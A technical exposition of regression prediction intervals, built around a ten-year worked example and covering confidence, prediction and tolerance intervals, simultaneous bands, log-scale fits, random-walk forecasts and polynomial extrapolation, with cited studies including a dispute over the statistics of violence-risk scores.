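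Year 15 has only one observation, but the formula also works for the average of years 14, 15 and 16, because the line's average height over those years is its height at year 15. The variance is 1/3 + 1.194 = 1.527, so the standard error is 1.24.

The three forecasts come from the same fitted line, so they share its error. If the line is too steep, all three are too high, and averaging them doesn't remove that error. Dividing the single-year figure of 1.48 by the square root of 3 therefore gives too small a standard error for the average, 0.85. Even an average over a hundred observations at x = 15 would have a standard error of 1.10. The discrepancy is larger for totals. If a company budgets for three years of sales, the standard error of the total is 3.71, but the same shortcut gives 2.56.

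### An observation that the line has already used

The year 10 observation, which was used in the fit, differs from the fitted line for the same two reasons as a new observation, but the variance of the difference is not the same because the covariance is no longer zero. The year 10 noise pulled the fitted line towards the year 10 observation, and the strength of that pull is the leverage h, which is 0.345.

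The line's variance at year 10 is hσ², and the covariance between the line's error and the year 10 noise is also hσ². The variance of the residual is therefore

σ² + hσ² − 2hσ² = σ²(1 − h)

The error in forecasting a new observation at x = 10 has variance σ²(1 + h), where h is the leverage at that point. With σ = 1, the standard deviation of this error is 1.16, compared with 0.81 for the residual at year 10. Residuals understate the forecast error because the line was fitted to the points in the table.

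We can check the formulas by leaving year 10 out. A line fitted to the first nine years predicts 29.47 for year 10. The outcome was 31, so the forecast would have been 1.53 too low, while the residual in the full table is only 1. Dividing that residual by 1 − h gives the same forecast error, 1/0.655 = 1.53. A forecast error is always larger in size than the residual for the same point once it is included in the fit, unless both are zero.

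### Measurement error and real variation

The noise can combine real variation with measurement error. For example, if a city's yearly unemployment rate is estimated from a survey, part of the scatter around the line is real, because unemployment is above the trend in some years. The rest is survey error, because the survey covers only some of the residents.

If the noise variance of 1 consists of 0.64 from real variation and 0.36 from survey error, the new-observation term in the prediction variance is 1 when the forecaster wants to predict a survey measurement and 0.64 when the forecaster wants to predict the true value.

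- For the published figure in year 15, both parts count, and the standard error is √(1.194 + 1) = 1.48.
- For the actual unemployment rate, only the real variation counts, and the standard error is √(1.194 + 0.64) = 1.35.
- If all of the scatter were survey error, the actual rate would lie exactly on the true line and the standard error would be 1.09.

The line's part stays at 1.194, because the forecaster fitted the line to survey figures with all their errors. If the city plans a survey four times as large for year 15, the survey error in that year's figure falls to 0.09 and the standard error for the published figure becomes 1.39.

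The regression can't make this split because it estimates only the total, s² = 1. The same ten figures could arise whether their scatter around the line came from the economy or from survey error. The forecaster needs outside evidence, such as two independent surveys in the same year. The actual rate is the same for both, so any difference between them is survey error.

### A new point after a weighted fit

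In the weighted example, the noise variance was 1 for the first five years and 1/4 for the last five. The fitted line had a variance of 0.467 at year 15. To get the variance of the prediction error for a new observation that year, the forecaster has to add the noise variance of year 15, which the fit does not determine.

If the observation in year 15 is as precise as those in the later years, the standard error is √(0.467 + 0.25) = 0.85. If it is as noisy as those in the early years, the standard error is √(0.467 + 1) = 1.21. The forecaster has to know how the new observation will be made, for example whether the improved instrument will still be working.

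After a weighted fit, R's predict function gives each new observation a weight of 1 by default when it computes prediction intervals at new inputs. It prints a warning that it is assuming constant prediction variance, but the warning is easy to miss.

The default weight of 1 for a new observation can make the prediction standard error wrong, because the scale of the weights is often arbitrary. R treats the weights as relative and estimates the scale from the residuals. If the forecaster enters the weights for the ten years as 1 and 4, a weight of 1 describes an early, noisy observation, and the prediction standard error at year 15 is 1.90. Entering them as 0.25 and 1 instead makes a weight of 1 describe a later, precise observation, and the prediction standard error drops to 1.33, although the fitted line and its own standard error of 1.07 stay the same. The user can avoid this by giving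 the function a weight for the new observation.

### When the outcome is yes or no

All the examples so far have outcomes that can take any value. Forecasters also predict events that either happen or don't, such as whether a violent offender will commit another violent act. The idea of an interval for one new case causes problems for these events, as a long dispute among forensic psychologists shows.

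The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide scores offenders on their history and characteristics and sorts them into nine categories. Its data covered 608 violent offenders, 192 of whom committed another violent act within up to ten years. The middle category had 116 offenders, and 35% of them were violent again within five years.

In 2007, Hart and colleagues published a range of 0.27 to 0.44 for the group's risk in this category and 0.03 to 0.91 for an individual's risk. They took the wider range to show that the test results were virtually meaningless for individuals. If they were right, much the same would apply to medical prognosis and insurance.

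Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, found the argument seriously mistaken. Hart and colleagues had used a standard formula for the confidence interval of a proportion, but replaced the 116 offenders with 1 while keeping the proportion at 35%. In a sample of one person, the proportion who reoffend can only be 0% or 100%. The formula is also inaccurate for a sample of one. If the true risk is 20%, its supposed 95% interval contains that risk only 80% of the time. The formula also still gives an interval for the group's risk, whatever the value of n.

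Cooke and Michie, critics of risk assessment, later applied the linear regression formula for a new observation, which has a 1 under the square root, to a logistic regression. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log-odds of an event and then converts the line's height into a probability. The formula requires outcomes to be normally distributed around the line, but in a logistic regression outcomes do not scatter around the line on the log-odds scale. Each person's outcome is a yes or a no, and chance only determines which one occurs, with the probability that the line gives. Cooke and Michie argued that their intervals did not narrow as the sample grew, but the constant 1 in the formula guarantees this for any data.

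For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the new-observation term is p(1 − p). At p = 0.35 this is 0.23, and its square root is 0.48. Unlike σ², this term depends only on p. A 95% range for the outcome has to include both "yes" and "no" unless p is below 5% or above 95%, so the range would be useless for almost everyone in the middle category even if the forecaster knew p exactly.

Could the critics have meant something else, namely that people in the same category have different risks? They surely do. But Imrey and Dawid show that data with one outcome per person can't reveal how much the risks differ. They compare two populations:

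- In one, everybody has a 60% risk.
- In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to.

If researchers draw two people at random from either population, the chances of getting two, one and no reoffenders are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. Larger samples don't help tell the populations apart, because the chances match for any number of people. It would help if researchers could observe each person over five separate periods, because people in the second population would give the same result every time, while most of those in the first would give a mixture.

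The forecaster with one survey a year had the same difficulty separating real variation from survey error, because there too each case provided only one number for estimating both.

I don't read the reply as a defence of any particular risk score, and Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use such scores. The critics still have a fair point, since a category's risk of 35% may differ greatly from the risk of a particular person in it. Imrey and Dawid show only that the range from 0.03 to 0.91 does not measure that difference.

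A probability can still be useful when the outcome is uncertain. Imrey and Dawid compare a coin flip to a 50% risk of attempted murder in the next week. Nobody can predict either outcome, but we would at least consider taking protective action against the murder attempt.

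## From a standard error to an interval

To turn a standard error into an interval, the forecaster multiplies it by a suitable number and goes that far above and below the forecast. With ten data points and normal noise, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.306. At year 15 this gives:

- 40 ± 2.52 for the true line, or 37.48 to 42.52 (the confidence interval for the line)
- 40 ± 3.42 for that year's observation, or 36.58 to 43.42 (the prediction interval)

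### Why the multiplier is 2.306

If the forecaster knew σ, the multiplier would be 1.96, because a normally distributed error falls within 1.96 standard deviations of zero 95% of the time. But the forecaster has only s, an imprecise estimate of σ from ten observations. In 95% of reruns, s would be between 0.52σ and 1.48σ. When s is too low, the interval is too narrow, and the wider intervals from reruns with a high s don't fully make up for this. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval for year 15 would contain the new observation in only about 91% of reruns.

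To find the right multiplier, divide the forecast error by its estimated standard error:

T = forecast error / (s√2.194)

The true standard deviation of the forecast error is σ√2.194, so the error equals σ√2.194 times a standard normal variable Z, which has mean zero and standard deviation 1. The √2.194 cancels, which leaves

T = Z / (s/σ)

The distribution of s/σ across reruns depends only on its 8 degrees of freedom, so the distribution of T has no unknown parameters. T follows Student's t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, and 95% of that distribution lies between −2.306 and 2.306. Its tails are longer than the normal distribution's because T becomes large when s happens to be small.

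This argument requires Z and s to be independent. They are independent when the noise is normal, because the fitted line's error is independent of the residuals and the noise in the new observation did not affect the fit. The same reasoning applies to the line, with 1.194 in place of 2.194, so both intervals use the same multiplier.

The multiplier falls as the data grow. It is 3.182 with five points, 2.048 with thirty and 1.962 with a thousand.

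### If the line's interval is used for an observation

Suppose the forecaster reports 40 ± 2.52 as the range for the next observation at year 15. The half-width of 2.52 is 1.70 prediction standard errors. A t variable with 8 degrees of freedom falls within 1.70 of zero about 87% of the time, so such a range would contain the observation that often.

The mistake is much worse near the middle of the data. At x = 5.5 the line's interval has a half-width of 0.73, which is only 0.70 prediction standard errors, so it would contain a new observation about 49% of the time.

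With more data, the line's interval contains an even smaller share of new observations, because the interval keeps shrinking while the scatter of new observations doesn't. With 1,000 points, the interval near the centre extends only 0.06σ on each side and contains about 5% of new observations.

The skin cancer data show the same pattern. At 40 degrees north, close to the average latitude in the data, Penn State gives a 95% interval for the average death rate of 144.6 to 155.6 per 10 million. Together with the wider prediction interval at that latitude, this implies that the interval for the average would contain a new place's death rate only about 22% of the time. At 28 degrees north, far from the average latitude, the interval for the average is 206.9 to 236.8, and the implied percentage rises to about 53%.

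### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the method of building intervals. If we reran the ten years many times and built a new interval for the line each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true line's height at year 15. Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021), in *Coverage Intervals*, stress that this gives no guarantee about the one interval the forecaster has, 37.48 to 42.52, which either contains the true height or doesn't.

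For a prediction interval, each rerun also includes a new observation at year 15, and the 95% is an average over all the reruns. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lizotte and Tahmasebi, 2018) illustrates how much coverage can vary around this average. A method is a valid 95% method if its intervals always contain exactly 95% of possible outcomes, but also if they contain all of them half the time and 90% the other half.

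For the ten years, the share depends on the true line and σ. If the true line is 9 + 2.1x, as before, and σ is 1, the interval from 36.58 to 43.42 contains 99.8% of the possible outcomes for year 15. If the true line's height in year 15 is 42 and σ is 1.5, the interval contains only 83%. The forecaster can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Over many reruns, the intervals for year 15 would contain, on average, exactly 95% of the possible outcomes. About 77% of the intervals would contain at least 95% of the outcomes, and about 14% would contain less than 90%.

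This matters most when the forecaster uses one fit many times. If x is an instrument setting and an engineer takes a thousand new readings at x = 15, the share of them inside the interval will be close to 99.8% in the first case and 83% in the second. Taking more new readings won't bring either figure closer to 95%, because every reading is compared with the same interval. All of these figures also depend on the model being right, which the next section examines with real series.

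A Bayesian interval does make a probability statement about the data at hand, but it needs a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed beforehand. The two kinds of interval can be almost identical. Stoudt and colleagues use sixteen measurements of the iron content of a powdered ore that NIST supplies as a reference material. The ordinary 95% interval for the average iron content is 66.85% to 67.35%, and their Bayesian interval, which uses a deliberately vague prior, is 66.86% to 67.35%.

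### Tolerance intervals

An engineer who will take a thousand readings may want a tolerance interval, which is built to contain at least a chosen share of them, such as 95%, with little risk of falling short. It requires two percentages. The content is the share of future observations the interval should contain, and the confidence is the share of reruns in which it should contain at least that share.

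Lizotte and Tahmasebi give an approximate formula for a linear fit. For the ten years, with a content of 95% and a confidence of 95%, it works as follows at x = 15:

1. Suppose σ is known to be 1 and the fitted line is wrong by its standard error, 1.09. An interval centred on the fitted line then needs a half-width of 2.74 to contain 95% of outcomes.
2. Allow for the risk that s is too small. The sum of squared residuals is above 2.73σ² in 95% of reruns and averages 8σ², so multiply by √(8/2.73) = 1.71.
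3. The half-width is 2.74 × 1.71 × s, or about 4.7.

The tolerance interval is therefore 40 ± 4.7, compared with 40 ± 3.4 for the prediction interval. Because of the approximation, the tolerance interval's actual confidence here is nearer 94%. The two intervals converge with more data. Near the centre of 1,000 points, the tolerance interval would be about ±2.04s and the prediction interval ±1.96s.

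We can compare all three intervals using the iron measurements. With no slope to fit, the sixteen measurements leave 15 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.131.

| Interval for the iron content | Range | Measurements inside |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 66.85% to 67.35% | 7 of 16 |
| 95% prediction interval for one new unit | 66.07% to 68.14% | 15 of 16 |
| Tolerance interval for 90% of units, with 95% confidence | 65.95% to 68.25% | 15 of 16 |

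The tolerance interval is the widest even though it is meant to contain only 90% of units. According to Stoudt and colleagues, the international guide to measurement uncertainty describes its "coverage intervals" most like tolerance intervals, but gives only one percentage for them. A reader may not be able to tell whether that percentage is the content or the confidence.

A valid prediction interval sometimes contains less than its stated share, so one shortfall is weak evidence against a method, though a long run of them is much stronger evidence. In *Reliable Prediction Intervals for Local Linear Regression*, Ghasemi Hamed and Ebadi Kivaj (2016) tested a common shortcut for models that fit a separate line around each input. The shortcut's interval is the prediction plus or minus a normal multiplier times the typical error from cross-validation (fitting to part of the data and predicting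 the rest). In 4,000 simulated cases, each with 1,000 points for fitting and 500 for testing, the intervals reached the stated share only 20 times. They point out that the shortcut ignores the sample size, uses the same width at every input and assumes that the fitted curve has no systematic error.

### The shape of the noise

The prediction interval depends on the noise being normal, however much data there is. With a huge data set, the fitted line is almost exactly the true line and s is almost exactly σ, so the 95% prediction interval is the true line plus or minus 1.96σ. Whether this range contains 95% of new observations depends only on the shape of the noise.

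Take noise with a long upper tail, such as an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero and standard deviation 1. Its lowest possible value is −1, but it has no highest value. With unlimited data, the normal formula gives these results:

| Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Misses below the interval | Misses above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.8% | none | 10.2% |
| 95% | 94.8% | none | 5.2% |
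| 99% | 97.2% | none | 2.8% |

The 95% interval misses almost the stated 5% of outcomes, but only by luck, and every miss is above the upper limit. That limit is too low for someone planning flood defences or spare capacity, because outcomes exceed it twice as often as the 2.5% they would expect. At 99%, misses are almost three times as common as the stated 1%. A later section covers ways to build an interval without assuming a normal shape.

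The line's interval depends less on the noise being normal than the prediction interval does. The fitted line's error is a weighted sum of all the noises in the data, and by the central limit theorem such a sum becomes close to normal as the number of terms grows, provided that no small group of terms dominates it. Penn State therefore accepts even substantial departures from normality for the line's interval when the sample is large, but not for the prediction interval.

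Ten points are a small sample, especially for extrapolation. In the forecast for year 15, the year 10 outcome has a weight of 0.62, so its noise alone accounts for about a third of the line's variance. If that noise is far from normal, the line's error will also be somewhat non-normal.

### Several forecasts from one fit

A forecaster who publishes a forecast for each of years 11 to 15 may want all five intervals to contain their observations. Five separate 95% intervals would all do so only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time if their errors were independent.

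The errors are not independent, because all five forecasts share the fitted line. The covariance between the line's errors at two inputs x1 and x2 is

σ²[1/n + (x1 − x̄)(x2 − x̄)/Sxx]

For years 11 and 15, with s = 1, the covariance between the line's errors is 0.1 + 5.5 × 9.5/82.5 = 0.733. Dividing this by the product of the line's two standard errors gives a correlation of 0.98, so the line is nearly always too high at both or too low at both. Each new observation adds independent noise, which leaves the covariance unchanged but increases the variances to 1.467 and 2.194. The correlation between the two forecast errors is 0.733/√(1.467 × 2.194) = 0.41.

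Positive correlation makes the intervals tend to miss together, so all five are correct somewhat more than 77% of the time. That rate would reach 95% only if they always missed together.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one interval misses can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so if each of g intervals has a 5%/g chance of missing, the chance of any miss is at most 5%. With five forecasts, each needs a 99% interval. Song's lecture notes, *Miscellaneous Topics*, give this correction for new observations alongside an alternative, Scheffé's method, which takes its multiplier from the F distribution, the distribution of the ratio of two independent variance estimates.

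| Number of forecasts | Bonferroni multiplier | Scheffé multiplier | Bonferroni interval for year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 40 ± 3.42 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 2.99 | 40 ± 4.08 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 3.49 | 40 ± 4.47 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 4.29 | 40 ± 4.97 |
| 10 | 3.83 | 5.79 | 40 ± 5.68 |

The two methods agree for a single forecast, but for two or more forecasts in the table, Bonferroni gives narrower intervals than Scheffé. Bonferroni works whatever the correlations between the errors are, but because it ignores them, its intervals are wider than necessary when the errors are strongly correlated. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) describes the sup-t band, which uses the correlations. Its multiplier comes from the distribution of the largest standardised error among all the estimates, which an analyst can simulate once the correlations are known.

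The same correction applies to a search for outliers. Comparing each of the ten observations with a line fitted to the other nine means making ten forecasts. Lecture notes from the University of New Mexico therefore use a Bonferroni threshold for the largest standardised error. This threshold is 4.03 for ten observations, compared with 2.36 for a single observation chosen in advance. The largest standardised error here is 1.29, for years 1 and 10, so there is no sign of an outlier.

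### A band for the whole line

Sometimes the forecaster wants limits that contain the whole true line. The Bonferroni correction can't provide them, because its multiplier grows indefinitely with the number of points, and a line has infinitely many. Holbrook Working and Harold Hotelling solved the problem in 1929, in a paper on the interpretation of trends.

Their solution works because a line has only two unknowns. Write the fitted line as a height at the mean input and a slope, whose errors are uncorrelated. Divide each error by its standard deviation to get two independent standard normal variables, U for the height and V for the slope. The line's error at any input, divided by its standard error, is then

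U cos θ + V sin θ

where the angle θ depends only on the input. At x = 5.5 the angle is zero and only the height matters. Far from the data it approaches 90 degrees in one direction and −90 degrees in the other, and the slope matters most.

The absolute value of this expression never exceeds √(U² + V²), the distance of the point (U, V) from the origin. So if that distance is below the multiplier, the true line is inside the band at every input, and we don't need to check each input separately.

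With σ known, U² + V² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which is below 5.99 in 95% of reruns, so the multiplier is √5.99 = 2.45. According to LibreTexts' *The Working-Hotelling Bands*, this is as far as Working and Hotelling got, because they took the variances as known and George Snedecor introduced the F distribution only in 1934. With s in place of σ, the multiplier becomes

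√(2F) = √(2 × 4.46) = 2.99

where 4.46 is the 95% point of the F distribution with 2 and 8 degrees of freedom.

At year 15 the band is 40 ± 3.26, compared with 40 ± 2.52 for the separate interval. Joining the separate 95% intervals across all inputs gives a narrower band, but that band contains the whole true line in only about 87% of reruns. The same problem arises with curves. *Bayesian Simultaneous Credible Bands for Polynomial Regression* (2026) notes that bands made by joining separate intervals always have lower coverage over a range of inputs than at a single input.

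The Working–Hotelling multiplier of 2.99 covers the line's height at every input at once, so it stays the same however many heights the forecaster reads off. For two heights, Bonferroni's multiplier of 2.75 gives narrower intervals, but for three or more, the Working–Hotelling band is narrower. The band doesn't apply to new observations, because each has its own noise, and among enough of them some will fall outside any fixed limits.

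The band covers all inputs from minus infinity to infinity, a wider range than most people need. Pan, Piegorsch and West (2003), in *Exact One-Sided Simultaneous Confidence Bands via Uusipaikka's Method*, calculate narrower bands for a limited range. Their example relates mercury in umbilical cord blood to the mother's daily mercury intake in the Faroe Islands, where people eat pilot whale meat. Health officials worry only about high levels, so the band needs only an upper limit. It also needs to cover only intakes between 0 and 675 micrograms a day.

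With twelve observations, their multiplier is 2.43 in the terms used here. It would be 2.86 for the two-sided Working–Hotelling band and 1.81 for an upper limit at one intake chosen in advance. At 650 micrograms a day, the upper limit for the average concentration is 3.124 micromoles per litre. An individual woman's level could be higher, because the band applies only to the average.

### Fits on a logarithmic scale

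Forecasters often fit a straight line to the logarithm of an outcome, for example when the outcome grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. They then have to convert the forecast back to the original units.

Suppose each of the ten outcomes in the table is 10 times the natural logarithm of a company's sales in millions of dollars. The fitted line then shows sales growing about 22% a year, and the forecast of 40 for year 15 means a logarithm of 4.0. The 95% prediction interval for the logarithm is 4.0 ± 0.342, or 3.658 to 4.342. Applying the exponential function to the forecast and both limits gives sales of $54.6 million, with an interval from $38.8 million to $76.8 million.

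The converted interval has the same coverage as the original. The exponential function preserves order, so sales are between the converted limits exactly when their logarithm is between the original limits.

But the interval is now lopsided, extending $15.8 million below the forecast and $22.2 million above it. Its limits are still symmetric as ratios, since the upper limit is 1.41 times the forecast and the forecast is 1.41 times the lower limit. Reporting it as "54.6 ± 19" would give the right width but put both limits too low.

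The converted forecast also has a different meaning. On the log scale, normal noise is symmetric, so the true line is both the mean and the median of the possible outcomes. Converting back preserves the median, because half the outcomes are still above it. It doesn't preserve the mean, which the long upper tail pulls upwards. With normal noise on the log scale, the mean is

median × exp(σ²/2)

In the sales example σ is about 0.1, so the mean is only 0.5% above the median. For the fusion researchers' power laws, with scatter of about 15%, the difference is about 1%. The difference grows quickly with the noise, though, reaching 13% at σ = 0.5 and 65% at σ = 1.

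The median is right if the forecaster wants a number that a single outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. For a total, it can be badly wrong. If a company has 1,000 similar shops and σ = 1 for each, adding up the 1,000 converted forecasts would give only about 61% of the expected total sales.

The confidence interval for the line changes meaning in the same way. For year 15 it becomes $42.4 million to $70.2 million, a 95% interval for the median of that year's possible sales. Stoudt and colleagues treat the mean and median of such a distribution as separate targets, each with its own interval. An interval for the mean also has to allow for error in the estimate of σ², because the mean, unlike the median, depends on σ².

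## When the noise or the straight line is wrong

The prediction standard error of 1.48 for year 15 depends on four assumptions: the noise is independent, the true line does not change, the line is straight, and the forecaster knows the input in advance. Changing these assumptions one at a time gives very different answers from the same ten observations.

| Assumption | Prediction standard error at x = 15 |
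|---|---|
| Straight line, independent noise, known input | 1.48 |
| Noise with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring years | 1.81 |
| Input uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 | 2.49 |
| Quadratic curve instead of a straight line | 3.84 |
| Random walk with drift instead of a fixed line | 5.03 |

### Correlated noise

Positively correlated noise makes the fitted line less certain, because years with high values come in runs, and a run near the end of the data tilts the line upwards.

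In the earlier example, with σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring years, the variance of the average outcome is 0.26 instead of 0.10, so ten such observations determine the average about as well as four independent ones. The variance of the slope rises from 0.012 to 0.023. At year 15 the line's variance is

0.260 + 9.5² × 0.0230 = 2.33

compared with 1.19 for independent noise. The parameter covariance from the ordinary formula is therefore about half what it should be.

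The forecaster's s is also too small, because a fitted line follows runs of high or low years and so leaves smaller residuals. The squared residuals add up to 5.5 on average instead of 8, so dividing by 8 gives an average estimated noise variance of 0.69. The calculated prediction standard error would typically be about 1.23, compared with 1.48 from the ordinary formula with the true noise variance and a true standard error of 1.81.

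Residuals are also a poor guide to whether the noise is correlated. With a true correlation of 0.5, the correlation between neighbouring residuals in a ten-point fit would typically be only about 0.1, because the line has already absorbed the slow swings. With independent noise it would be about −0.2. In the table of residuals for the ten years it is −0.75, so these data show no sign of positive correlation. (Noise that alternates between high and low has the opposite effect, and the formula then overstates the line's error.)

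Correlation also makes the next error partly predictable. If the noise in year 10 was +1, the best guess for the noise in year 11 is +0.5, and the standard deviation of what remains is √0.75 = 0.87 instead of 1. By year 15 the best guess is only +0.03.

### A level that drifts

With correlated noise of this kind, the outcome still returns to a fixed line sooner or later. In a random walk with drift, it never has to:

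this year's outcome = last year's outcome + drift + new noise

A shock in one year now carries over into every later year. If a factory closes, for example, output stays lower until something else raises it.

The ten outcomes give nine yearly changes: 0, 4, 0, 3, 2, 1, 4, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, so the estimated drift is 2 per year, the same as the slope of the fitted line. The forecast starts from the last outcome, 31, instead of from the line, so the forecast for year 15 is 31 + 5 × 2 = 41.

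Two things can make this forecast wrong, and both grow with the number of steps ahead, h:

forecast error = h × (error in drift) − (sum of h new noises)

Let K² be the variance of the noise in a single step and T the number of steps observed. The average of T changes has variance K²/T, so the first part has variance h²K²/T. The second part has variance hK². The new noises did not affect the estimated drift, so the variances add:

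Var(forecast error) = K²(h + h²/T)

For the ten years, the squared differences between the changes and 2 add up to 26, so K² = 26/8 = 3.25. With h = 5 and T = 9, the variance is 3.25 × (5 + 2.78) = 25.3, and its square root is 5.03. The 95% prediction interval is 41 ± 11.6, more than three times as wide as the interval from the fixed line.

| Year | Prediction standard error, fixed line | Prediction standard error, random walk |
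|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.21 | 1.90 |
| 15 | 1.48 | 5.03 |
| 20 | 1.91 | 8.28 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 14.47 |

The h²/T term resembles the pivot term for the fixed line, since both come from an error in the slope multiplied by a distance. The fixed line has no equivalent of the h term. With unlimited data, the fixed line's prediction standard error falls to σ at every input, while the random walk's falls only to K√h, which grows with the horizon.

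Software may leave out the h²/T term, which accounts for uncertainty in the drift. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), on the blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman compares two R functions that fit this model, only one of which includes that uncertainty. Leaving it out would reduce the standard error for the ten years from 5.03 to 4.03. A cruder shortcut is to multiply the one-step variance by h whatever the model. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) warns that this is correct only for a random walk.

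If the level drifts and the forecaster fits a straight line anyway, the forecast is only slightly worse. At year 15 its typical error is 3.07K, compared with 2.79K for the random-walk forecast. But the standard error calculated from the residuals is only about 1.33K, so the typical error is 2.3 times that standard error.

### Which model do the ten years support?

Around a fixed line, an unusually high outcome is normally followed by a smaller rise or a fall, because the noise in each outcome is independent of the noise in the last. Large and small changes therefore tend to alternate, and in a long series the correlation between neighbouring changes would be −0.5, compared with zero in a random walk.

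For the ten years it is −0.77, which reflects the same alternation we saw in the residuals. With normal noise, and with the starting level, slope and noise variance left open, the data are about 12 times as probable under the fixed line as under the other model.

The example is unusually tidy, though. A more typical ten-point series from a fixed line would favour the correct model by only about 2.5 to 1, and one from a random walk by about 4 to 1. These odds are too weak to decide between models whose standard errors differ by a factor of three. Economists use unit-root tests to tell the two models apart, but these tests have little power on short series.

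The forecaster then has to rely on knowledge of the subject to choose between a fixed line and a random walk. Survey error in one year doesn't carry over to the next, which favours a fixed line. A cheaper way of making something usually stays in use, which favours a random walk for costs.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random-walk formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They used the logarithm of cost because many costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. Most of the series were too short for unit-root tests, some with only 15 or 20 points, but together they were enough to test whether the formula predicts the size of the errors correctly.

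Farmer and Lafond tested their forecasts on past data. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and the step variance from the five yearly changes leading up to it, forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so that they could compare errors for a volatile technology like DNA sequencing with errors for a steady one like milk.

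With only five changes, the formula predicts large errors. At 20 years ahead, h + h²/T is 20 + 80 = 100, so the typical error is ten times the standard deviation of a single step. The 80 comes from error in the estimated drift. Also estimating K from so few changes doubles the average squared error after the division.

The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent steps would produce. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by letting each step share part of its noise with the step before, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between neighbouring steps. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year creates correlation between the yearly changes.

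Farmer and Lafond chose the correlation value to fit the forecast errors. Estimating it from the individual series gave a much lower value, which their tests on the forecast errors rejected. Still, the value they chose matched the errors at 20 different horizons, which no single value was guaranteed to do. They acknowledge that the correlation probably differs between technologies and that the size of the differences can't be measured from short series.

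The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole series. A forecaster partway through one of those series could not have known to drop it. Even among the remaining 53, costs at long horizons tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

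They also found the random walk more accurate on average than a fitted trend line, especially a few years ahead. A trend line can miss even the current cost if the latest observations have moved away from it.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how much the correlation matters. Prices had fallen about 10% a year up to 2013, and the yearly change in the logarithm of the price had a standard deviation of about 0.15. They gave a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. If the yearly changes are treated as independent, the same calculation gives about 1.3%.

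### A curve that looks like a line

Neither the standard error of the line nor the prediction standard error allows for curvature in the true relationship.

Suppose the true relationship for the ten years bends very slightly upwards, by adding

0.02 × [(x − 5.5)² − 8.25]

to a straight line. Subtracting 8.25 makes the added curve average zero over the ten years, so the fitted line still estimates the straight part correctly. Within the data, the curve is never more than 0.24 from the straight part. At year 15 it is 1.64 above it, which is more than the whole prediction standard error of 1.48.

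The forecaster is unlikely to notice the bend, because its coefficient of 0.02 is less than half its standard error, which is 0.044 when σ = 1. The bend also causes the same forecast error of 1.64 in every rerun of the ten years. Taking a hundred observations at each input would make the line's standard error very small but would not reduce that error.

A quadratic fitted to the ten outcomes has a coefficient of 0.045 on its squared term, with a standard error of 0.043. These data therefore give almost no reason to prefer the quadratic to the line, but its forecast for year 15 is 43.7 instead of the line's 40. The quadratic's prediction standard error is 3.84, and its 95% prediction interval runs from about 34.6 to 52.8.

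The standard error grows because small errors in the curvature have large effects far from the centre of the data. An error in the slope is multiplied by the distance from the centre, while an error in the coefficient of the squared term is multiplied by roughly the square of that distance, so its contribution to the variance grows roughly as the fourth power. Cowden (1963), in *The Perils of Polynomials*, gives the general rule that the variance for a polynomial trend of degree m grows with distance as a polynomial of degree 2m. Far from the data, doubling the distance therefore doubles the standard error of a straight line, but multiplies that of a quadratic by four and that of a cubic by eight.

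With ten inputs and σ = 1, the standard error of the fitted trend is:

| Input x0 | Straight line | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 1.09 | 3.73 | 13.45 |
| 20 | 1.63 | 8.94 | 51.81 |

The three fits are almost equally certain at the edge of the data, but ten years later the cubic is practically useless. Cowden called it "extremely dangerous" to extrapolate a polynomial trend. Cowden's study covered mainly this statistical error and left out the chance that the polynomial is the wrong shape.

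The straight line has a smaller standard error because the forecaster has assumed that the curvature is exactly zero, so the smaller figure doesn't make the line the safer choice. It is justified if the assumption comes from a good theory, but if the only support is a failure to detect a bend in ten points, something closer to the quadratic's figure better reflects the uncertainty.

### Inputs that have to be forecast

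When the input is something like next year's oil price, the error in predicting it adds a term to the variance. Write x̂ for the predicted price and v for the amount by which the actual price turns out to be higher. The outcome is then a + b(x̂ + v) plus noise, and subtracting it from the forecast gives

forecast error = (fitted line − true line at x̂) − bv − new noise

If v averages zero and is independent of the other two errors, the variance is

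Var(forecast error) = σ²[1 + 1/n + (x̂ − x̄)²/Sxx] + b²Var(v)

With the ten outcomes, a predicted input of 15 and a standard deviation of 1 for v, the new last term is 2² × 1 = 4. It raises the total variance from 2.194 to 6.194 and the prediction standard error from 1.48 to 2.49. Almost two-thirds of the variance now comes from the input, and neither more data nor a better fit would reduce that part.

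The new noise may not be independent of v. For example, a recession could lower both the oil price and the noise in the outcome. The variance then has a further term, 2b Cov(v, new noise). If the correlation between v and the new noise is 0.5, this term adds 2 to the variance and raises the standard error to 2.86.

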